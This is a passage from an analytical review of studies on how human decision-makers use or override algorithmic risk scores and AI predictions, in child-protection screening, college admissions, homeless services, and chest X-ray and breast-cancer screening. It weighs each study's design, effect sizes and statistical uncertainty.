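The outcomes also depend on other people's judgment. The agency and the courts decide whether to remove a child, and a new report requires a neighbour, teacher or doctor to notice something and call. If people report Black families more readily, as some of the screeners believed, a tool that predicts new reports will look accurate partly because it predicts the callers' bias.

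De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured how often investigations led the agency to offer services. The share rose from 18% before the tool to 21% afterwards. The researchers read this as a sign that staff were choosing cases better, but the agency might also have become more willing to offer services. Neither figure covers families the agency did not investigate.

### Arbitrary scores in college admissions

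The Allegheny researchers knew which scores were wrong, but they could not choose who received them. In a college admissions experiment, by contrast, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the score that expert reviewers saw, using two models that were about equally accurate. The paper, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether reviewers would filter out arbitrary differences between the models or pass them on to applicants.

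The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Both models used past decisions to predict an applicant's chance of admission and gave a score from 1 to 10. They differed only in that one was trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. They still gave 73% of applicants different scores, which were about 2 points apart on average. A virtual coin flip decided which model's score the admissions officers saw for each application.

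If the displayed score sways officers, applicants should be admitted more often when the coin happens to pick the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

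The result is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an extra 0.42 percentage points would mean a tenth more admissions. Given the standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 1.1 points, or more than a quarter, which would matter to an applicant near the borderline.

Even if the true effect is zero, officers may have ignored the scores rather than filtered them. An officer who filters well would use the accurate information in a score and disregard the part that depends on the choice of model, so the coin flip would not affect their decisions. It would also not affect an officer who never looks at the scores, but that officer would gain nothing from the algorithm. The models were trained to predict the university's decisions, so applicants with higher displayed scores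 would get in more often even if no officer looked at the scores. Lee and colleagues cite this pattern as their reason for calling the scores "consequential inputs."

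## Caseworkers in a child-protection trial and in homeless services

The Allegheny studies judged screeners partly by later removals and new reports, which the agency's own decisions can affect. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, Grimon and Mills instead used hospital records to measure harm to children. Children seem to have suffered less harm when the staff deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score. But staff did not investigate high-scoring families more often, so the benefit does not seem to have come from following the score more closely.

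### What the trial randomised

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The first time a household came up, the software randomly set whether staff could see its scores, and that setting stayed the same if someone reported the household again.

Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to choose which families to investigate. For each report they read the hotline worker's account of the allegation, looked up the family's history, checked the tool and talked until they agreed. They investigated about 30% of the children. When a score was available, they recorded it in their notes in 73% of cases.

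The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The predicted chance of removal was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mostly on the household's past dealings with the agency, which staff could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, so in every case staff had information the model lacked.

The tool made no recommendation, so there was nothing to override in the strict sense. Grimon and Mills compare the teams' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Relative to that rule, investigating a child outside the top 30% is a harsh override, and not investigating a child within it is a lenient one.

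### Outcomes from hospitals

Hospitals record children's injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. This eases the selective labels problem because the outcome data cover every child and come from people who had no part in the agency's decision.

The decision to investigate can still affect the outcome. A social worker who visits may send a child to a doctor, who then finds an old injury, so the researchers ignored the first 30 days after each report. An investigation may also prevent injuries, so the records can't show how an investigated child would have fared without one.

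The researchers chose six kinds of hospital visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment:

| Visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
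| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The main result is a 21% fall in injuries, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six estimates point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one visit can count toward several of them.

An index combining the six measures of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had not specified this index in advance, and a simple count of distinct visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. That estimate is statistically much stronger (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance either.

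Two checks support a real effect. Lower-priority hospital visits did not fall, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, a temporary fault kept staff from seeing the score when they looked for it, and those children did no better than the comparison group. However, the researchers had to drop 481 children because of software problems with the random assignment. The trial provides reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that access to the score reduced harm.

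### Different children with the same scores

Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, whether or not they could see the score. There are sensible reasons for this. State law requires teams to investigate some allegations and forbids them to investigate others, whatever the family's history. The agency had also already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another investigation might have achieved little.

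Although teams did not follow the score, Grimon and Mills argue that it helped them choose better among children with similar scores. Their main test compares harm among the children whom teams left alone, with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 children, of whom 100 would be injured without an investigation, and teams investigate 300. If teams without the score investigate 30 of the 100, then 70 of the 700 children they leave alone will be injured, or 10%. If teams with the score investigate 44 of the 100, then 56 of the 700 will be injured, or 8%. Because the two groups started out alike, less harm among the children left alone in the group with the score means that teams there investigated more of the children in danger.

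In the trial, the harm index for children who were not investigated was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score (standard error 0.033). Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

Since the rate of investigation at each score barely changed, these improvements suggest that the teams' choices drew on something beyond the score. The teams could have used the new allegation, or details in the family's file that a single score didn't capture. Of these, only the allegation would be information that no version of this tool could have used.

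The teams do less well on two further tests. Among children scoring 16 or more, those whom teams investigated without seeing the score had *less* hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months than those they left alone, by 0.24 standard deviations. When teams saw the score, the two groups had similar levels of harm. A broader measure of predicted harm, covering children at all scores, shows a similar change. On these measures, teams did worse than choosing at random without the score, and about as well as choosing at random with it. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the teams chose well when they departed from the score.

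The estimates also imply a large difference in how much harm investigations prevented with and without the score. If the children left alone were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the investigated children must have started out about 0.14 more at risk, because fewer than half as many children were investigated as left alone. Yet they ended up with slightly less harm than the children investigated without the score. By a rough calculation, each investigation must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than it did in the other group. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care had harm only 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. An effect this large is possible, since a visit can lead to further help, but chance may have inflated the estimates.

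### What the teams discussed

The teams' written notes offer some evidence about how they used the score. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and on the current allegation.

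This is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. The tool listed a score for every child in the report, which alone may have led people to mention siblings. Words such as "prior" and "past" may refer to history that the score already summarised.

Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty and did not fall at all in the others. The pattern was similar for cases with long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. This is consistent with the score helping most when a case was hard to assess. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that a simple reminder to think about family history might have had some of the same effect, whatever the score.

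### Investigations of Black children

Among children who scored below the median, teams that worked without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the score, the gap was about 2 points. Harm to the low-scoring Black children did not detectably rise.

These figures come from only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The preregistered version of the test shows a smaller effect that could easily be chance, as does the comparison across Black children at all scores. The estimates for differences in *harm* by race, ethnicity, sex and income are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for these differences, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

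If the fall in investigations is real, it supports following the score. Investigating a low-scoring child is a harsh override of the hypothetical rule, and the score seems to have reduced such overrides for Black children without visible harm. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' departures from the tool narrowed the racial gap.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial randomised access to a score, so it can show that access improved decisions. Whether departures from the score improved decisions is a separate question, which would require a third group of families for whom the agency simply followed the score. The law ruled that out. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate what would have happened, using the families whose scores the teams could not see:

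| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm under the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | As recorded |
| Investigate | Leave alone | As recorded, assuming the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Leave alone | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit |

For the last row, they replace a child's recorded harm $y_i$ with

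$$\max(y_i - R,\; H_{\min}),$$

where $R$ is the assumed benefit of an investigation and $H_{\min}$ is the harm index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. A child who never went to hospital therefore gains nothing from an investigation, however large $R$ is.

The assumption in the third row favours the algorithm, because if investigations protect children, some of those the teams investigated would have been worse off under the algorithm. The calculation also assumes that $R$ is the same for every child, that the agency would investigate 30% of children either way, and that the agency could ignore its legal duties to investigate some families and not others. The calculation counts only harm that leads to a hospital visit.

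Teams with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm when $R$ was below 1 standard deviation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At larger values of $R$, the two were about equal. The trial therefore does not establish the abstract's claim that humans with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation" in efficiency, though the claim may well be true, given how much the calculation favours the algorithm.

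The most useful evidence about overrides comes from high-scoring children whom the teams left alone. No investigation changed these children's outcomes, so their hospital records show directly how the lenient overrides turned out. Among children scoring 20, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison group's average for those left alone by teams without the score, and about 0.1 above it for those left alone by teams with the score (p = 0.070 for the difference). A rule requiring an investigation at a score of 20 might have prevented a lot of harm where teams lacked the score, but there would have been little left to prevent where they had it.

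Teams that had seen the score seem to have judged fairly well which high-scoring families they could safely leave alone. Their decisions to investigate low-scoring children are harder to assess, because we can't observe what would have happened to those children without an investigation. Showing that departures from the score helped overall would require evidence that investigating these children prevented more harm than investigating high-scoring children in their place would have.

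The algorithm's effect on who gets investigated is easier to estimate because doing so requires no assumptions about harm. Following the score at the same overall investigation rate would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) is more favourable to following the score. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial. The paper studies a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limit.

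The trial was not randomised. Morning teams investigated 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%, and the two groups handled somewhat different reports. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a design that compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, but later say that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. Their main tables instead compare cases where teams used the tool with cases where they did not, and teams may have chosen to use it in unusual cases.

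In the child-protection trial, teams investigated modestly fewer lower-risk families when they used the tool, with no clear change for higher-risk families, and the effects faded with time. Teams still departed from the score a great deal. Without the tool, they investigated families in the "very high" risk category 12 to 16 percentage points *less* often than families in the "very low" category, and using the tool made little difference to this gap.

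Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that following the score would have worked better than the staff's decisions, because the score predicted which children the agency would remove within two years and the decisions did not. Investigations often uncover grounds for removal, which should make the staff's choices look more accurate than they were, so this effect doesn't weaken the conclusion. But an investigation may also bring a family help that prevents a removal, which would make a good decision to investigate look like a mistake.

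The staff also had to answer a different question, whether the new allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. A team could rightly decline to investigate a trivial complaint, even if something much worse happened a year later.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring families by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Judging by the Colorado results for children scoring 20, such a rule may add little once teams can see the score, although conditions in the two counties may differ.

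### Homeless services in St. Louis

Child-protection teams mostly decide whether to act, while caseworkers in homeless services must also decide which households get the scarcest help. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studies caseworkers in St. Louis who placed households in emergency shelter or transitional housing between 2007 and 2014. Transitional housing offered more support and generally did more to keep people from becoming homeless again.

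No algorithm advised these caseworkers, so they had no recommendations to override. The city also had no formula for deciding who got which service. The researchers built a rule from the caseworkers' own decisions by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like age, income and calls to the housing hotline. They counted a placement as discretionary, meaning a departure from the caseworkers' usual practice, when it differed from the tree's prediction. This happened for 3,065 of 12,546 households, or 24%.

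Most of this discretion probably did not depend on private information. Much of what looks like discretion followed a rule based on recorded facts that was too detailed for the short tree to capture. Given one household that received transitional housing and one that did not, the short tree correctly identified the recipient 87% of the time, and a more complex model using the same recorded facts did so 94% of the time. For emergency shelter, the figures were 76% and 95%.

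To see whether the departures went to households that would benefit more, Pokharel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each household's chance of becoming homeless again after either kind of help. The benefit of transitional housing is

$$MB = P(\text{return} \mid \text{shelter}) - P(\text{return} \mid \text{transitional housing}).$$

Caseworkers moved 688 households up from shelter, the tree's prediction, to transitional housing. These households had a higher average estimated benefit than 1,000 random groups of the same size drawn from households the tree had assigned to shelter. So caseworkers tended to move up households that stood to gain more.

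Caseworkers also moved 749 households down, from predicted transitional housing to shelter. A caseworker trying to do the most good would choose the households with the least to lose. But the estimated benefit these households lost was at the 34th percentile of the random groups, about what a lottery would produce. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that caseworkers avoided doing harm. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that caseworkers showed no skill at identifying the households that needed transitional housing least.

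The result for upward moves also depends on the model, because nobody observed how a household would have done with the other kind of help. As with the imputed outcomes in New York, private information could distort the estimates. For example, if caseworkers gave transitional housing to people who seemed unusually motivated, some of the housing's estimated benefit could be due to the people themselves. Households moved in either direction also had lower vulnerability scores, which are based on recorded facts, than the average household with the same predicted placement.

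Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, use the same records to ask *when* caseworkers depart from the tree. They model a caseworker who can make only a limited number of overrides, because there are few places in transitional housing or because managers object to too many exceptions. Let $V(\tau, k)$ be the total welfare she can expect to achieve with $\tau$ decisions and $k$ overrides left. She should override only if the gain $\Delta$ is at least

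$$V(\tau-1, k) - V(\tau-1, k-1),$$

which is the value of keeping that override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. In each case, overriding has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 25% chance of gaining 2 and a 25% chance of gaining 10. Saving the override for the second case is worth 3 on average, so she should use it in the first case if it would gain 10 but not if it would gain 2. She may therefore follow the rule even when she disagrees with it.

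If all the gains were 10 times larger, she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the rate of overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains but not on their overall size. She tends to do better by waiting when a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, and she should use her overrides earlier when the gains are fairly similar.

The St. Louis records are consistent with the idea that scarcity affects placements. The odds that caseworkers moved a household down to shelter were 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of people who had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds were 16% higher when more people had left shelters. Caseworkers also deviated from the tree more often on Mondays, but this could be because a different mix of households arrives after a weekend.

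The 2026 paper does not measure how much households benefited, so it doesn't show whether the open places went to those that would benefit most. Vacancies could make this easier to study, because they affect who gets transitional housing for reasons that may have little to do with the household. Researchers could compare households that arrived just after a place opened with similar households that arrived when there was none.

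## Radiologists who disagree with an image-reading system

Child-protection teams may learn things about a family from a caller that no score includes. Radiologists have less private information of this kind because they and an image-reading system usually look at the same image, though they may know the patient's history or notice something the software misses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine such knowledge with an AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them.

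### An experiment with chest X-rays

The 227 radiologists in the study read X-rays of 324 past patients, so their decisions didn't affect anyone's care. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the patient's history, with the X-ray and the AI's predictions, and with all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

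Most participants read 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read each of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These two smaller groups show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed between conditions.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that estimates the probability of each of several chest conditions from the image alone. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in July 2023, and the latest version, from August 2026, still uses this model. Newer systems may be more accurate. The AI made no recommendation, so a radiologist who reported 10% when it predicted 60% was disagreeing with a prediction rather than overriding a decision.

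Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. To label every case, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read them all, along with each patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. This avoids the selective labels problem, but it measures whether a reading agrees with the experts rather than whether it is correct.

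The main analysis covers two broad conditions, one affecting the lungs and the other the heart and central chest. The estimates imply these averages:

| What the radiologist saw | Distance from the specialists' answer | Distance from the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.211 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 | 0.172 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 0.221 | 0.173 |

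If a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30% and the specialists say it is present, her answer is 0.70 away from theirs. Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists about 4% closer to the specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions brought them no closer, and the estimate is precise enough that an improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Yet their answers moved nearly a fifth closer to the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it.

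The AI ranks a patient with a condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it about 85% of the time, and it outperforms 78% of the radiologists on this measure. A formula that combines the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own reading reaches 88%. The radiologists therefore had information that was missing from the AI's prediction, although some of it may have come from reading the image better rather than from the patient's history.

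The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose opinion counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' answers with the average view of the other participants, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The finding that radiologists don't benefit from seeing the AI's output depends less on this choice, since the improvement is only about 3% even under the most favourable alternative standard.

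The evidence that clinical history helps is weaker. The specialists had also read the history, so participants who saw it may have been drawn towards the specialists' answers. The benefit also shrinks enough that it could be due to chance when the researchers either keep only clear-cut cases or correct for radiologists who habitually overstate or understate probabilities.

### Two errors in using the prediction

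The AI's predictions helped radiologists when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, after receiving more of it, so the radiologists must have been misusing the predictions.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answer before and after seeing the AI. Let $h$ be the probability she gives on her own, $a$ the AI's prediction, $p$ the probability she gives after seeing it, and $Y=1$ a condition that is present. Their best-fitting model is

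$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d\,\log\frac{h}{1-h} + b\,\log\frac{P(a\mid Y=1)}{P(a\mid Y=0)}.$$

The first term on the right is her own opinion. The second is the AI's evidence, which is strong if the AI makes this prediction much more often for patients who have the condition than for those who don't. A radiologist who used the evidence perfectly would set both weights, $d$ and $b$, to 1, and would work out the AI's evidence by comparing only patients who looked the same to her.

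The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect." It wastes information, but they prove that it could not make decisions worse if it were the only error. A radiologist who gives her own opinion its full weight and the AI too little adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so any change the AI causes in her decision is an improvement.

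The other error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of one's own. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put one patient's chance at 30%. The AI predicts 40%, based on the same shadow. If it usually predicts 50% for patients who look like this to her, 40% is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. If she instead treated the prediction as new evidence of disease because it is well above 15%, she would raise her estimate to about 40% with the weights above.

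In 22.5% of the readings, the AI's evidence pointed one way on its own and the other way once the researchers accounted for what the radiologist already knew. In these cases, seeing the AI's output moved radiologists 0.042 further from the specialists' answer. In the quarter of all cases where treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's would not overstate it, seeing the output moved radiologists 0.095 closer. It moved them 0.032 further away in the rest.

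Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not be enough, because of the second error. They gave it too little weight overall, but they also let it sway them when it repeated or even contradicted what they had seen. The evidence for underweighting is stronger, because underweighting appears in every version of the model. The evidence for the second error depends on which model fits best, and the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports a different experiment on AI advice, also finds that people underweight it.

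About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work on the same data, which found that experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits, but a realistic view of one's own accuracy does.

### Dividing cases between radiologist and AI

If radiologists misuse predictions, a hospital might do better to split the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best rule for using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing, and inferred from participants' choices that a missed diagnosis is about twice as bad as a false alarm.

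For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If missed diagnoses are extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should instead see the AI's output in most cases, about 79% when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000.

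The AI does best alone when it is confident that the condition is absent, and radiologists do better than the AI when it is unsure. Too few patients had very high predictions to say much about cases where the AI was confident that a condition was present.

The calculation treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the cases they receive as they did before. But a radiologist who knows that the AI handles the easy cases may become more suspicious of the rest. The researchers cite a 2025 follow-up by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, on how such systems change people's expectations. They also leave open whether training or long practice could correct the two errors.

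### Alerts in German breast screening

Working clinics don't have a panel of specialists to supply the answer for every image. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 in the PRAIM project, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either found something suspicious, they met with a head radiologist and decided whether to recall her for more tests, which could include a biopsy.

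For each examination, radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI from the company Vara. The software tagged the least suspicious images as normal. It gave no help with the most suspicious ones until the radiologist had reached her own view. If she saw nothing suspicious, an alert then marked the worrying area, and she had to either accept the alert or reject it, which counts as a lenient override.

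| Examinations in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated highly suspicious by the software | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Alert accepted and woman recalled | 541 |
| Alert accepted and cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, just over half of those they saw. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, which means many of the radiologists' first judgments were wrong. But we can't credit the software with finding all 204 cancers, because the second radiologist might have found some without it.

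It is much harder to say whether radiologists were right to reject the other alerts. Only recalled women have biopsies, so outcomes are missing for the lenient overrides, whereas in bail they are missing for the harsh ones. A woman whose radiologist rejected the alert had no further tests unless someone else raised a concern. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, radiologists dismissed about 220 cancers. If only 1% of these women had cancer, they dismissed about 12. The clinic's records at the time would look the same in both cases.

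Harsh overrides are easier to assess here. They occur when doctors recall a woman whose images the software tagged as normal, and her tests then show whether she has cancer. In the control group, the software also rated every image, but neither radiologist saw the result:

| Images tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 8,032 | 5,454 |
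| Woman recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancer confirmed | 20 | 25 |

In the AI group, doctors recalled 1,905 women whose images the software would have dismissed. They found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women recalled, compared with about one in six for other recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if the software had dismissed all of these images automatically, the AI group's detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

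The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. They found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. By a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The median reading time was 16 seconds for images with a visible tag and 30 seconds for images that the software left unclassified, though easy images would take less time anyway.

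Overall, after adjustment for who read the images and what the software predicted, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. Some of the authors also work for Vara. The increase was clearest for cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never cause harm. This makes it harder to judge whether a radiologist was wrong to reject an alert, because a woman isn't always better off knowing about a cancer that a biopsy finds.

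### Who raised the alarm in Stockholm

In a trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, called ScreenTrustCAD, software from the company Lunit acted as an independent third reader beside two radiologists, according to DOTmed, a medical news site. If any of the three flagged a woman's mammogram, doctors discussed whether to recall her. Of 54,991 women, the readers flagged 5,489 and the doctors recalled 1,348, as Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports. The recall rate depended heavily on who had raised the alarm, according to figures in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*:

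| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that doctors dismissed more than 95% of the alarms that only the AI had raised. But the women they did recall on the AI's alarm were more likely to have cancer (a higher positive predictive value, or PPV) than those they recalled on a radiologist's alarm. The researchers worried that radiologists agreed with the AI too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong.

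The higher share of cancers among recalled women whom only the AI had flagged is weaker evidence of excessive distrust than it seems. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women and a single radiologist flags another 1,000. Doctors recall 46 from the first group, of whom 8 have cancer (17%), and 142 from the second, of whom 7 have cancer (5%). These rates don't show that the doctors should have recalled more of the AI's group, because the 46 were presumably the most worrying cases, and the next hundred might have included ten cancers or none. To show that the doctors dismissed too many of the AI's flags, researchers would need to know how often the women who were almost recalled had cancer.

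The AI's agreement with a radiologist is also hard to interpret. Doctors recalled 38.6% of women whom both the AI and one radiologist had flagged, nearly three times the rate for women flagged by one radiologist alone. The doctors may have deferred to the AI, or the images that both had flagged may have looked worse.

### Cancers that appear later

When radiologists wrongly dismiss an alert, the missed cancer sometimes appears later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers in MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with two radiologists and no AI. The difference of about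 11 cancers could easily be chance. The trial was designed to check whether AI support led to noticeably more interval cancers, and found that it did not.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Combined with the interval-cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without. Screening with AI support therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, although the second number is very uncertain. Many of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. If a radiologist rejected an alert for such a cancer, the rejection would look correct in any study that checks it only against interval cancers.

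The trial compares two ways of running a screening programme, so it doesn't show how often radiologists were right to overrule the AI. To measure that, researchers need to match each interval cancer with the AI's reading of the earlier image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* does this for Google's system, using 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 25% of the interval cancers, which doctors had missed. It also caught 54.1% of all cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, but gave slightly more false alarms.

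Those doctors never saw the AI's result, so they could not have overridden it. Even if they had seen it, they would have needed to trust its alerts, and the Stockholm doctors recalled fewer than one in twenty women flagged by the AI alone. An interval cancer also doesn't prove that an earlier alert was right, because the tumour may have begun after the screening or in a different part of the breast.

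A faster check is to act on some of the disagreements immediately. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and doctors diagnosed 11 more with AI support. A clinic could go further by offering extra tests to a random sample of women whose AI alerts its radiologists had rejected, much as the company in Cowgill's hiring experiment interviewed applicants whom its screeners would have turned down.

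### Skill or caution

Radiologists differ greatly in how often they reject an AI's findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

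Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but deaths are too rare and have too many other causes to show which explanation is correct.

The differences between radiologists are ambiguous too. A radiologist who rejects many positive findings may be good at spotting false alarms, or may require more evidence before diagnosing a clot. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) developed a way to separate skill from the threshold for making a diagnosis, using pneumonia diagnoses that radiologists made without AI. The data cover more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

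The method relies on quasi-random assignment of patients to radiologists. Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed | Correct diagnoses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

Radiologist B diagnoses more patients than radiologist A and misses fewer cases. A could do the same by lowering her threshold for diagnosis, so the two may be equally skilled. Radiologist C also diagnoses more patients than A but misses more cases. Lowering the threshold only adds diagnoses, so it can't increase the number of missed cases. C must therefore be worse than A at telling who is ill.

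Researchers can make this comparison without knowing which diagnoses were correct. They can observe how many patients each radiologist diagnoses, and how many she misses if those patients later return with pneumonia. Each radiologist has the same number of ill patients, so C's 5 extra misses mean she made 5 fewer correct diagnoses than A, and the rest of her diagnoses must be false alarms. Ben-Michael and colleagues used similar reasoning in the Wisconsin bail trial.

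Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions. According to Health Imaging, a patient's estimated chance of a missed diagnosis ranges from 0.2% to 1.8% depending on the radiologist's skill, and the most skilled radiologists tended to be older and to spend longer on their reports.

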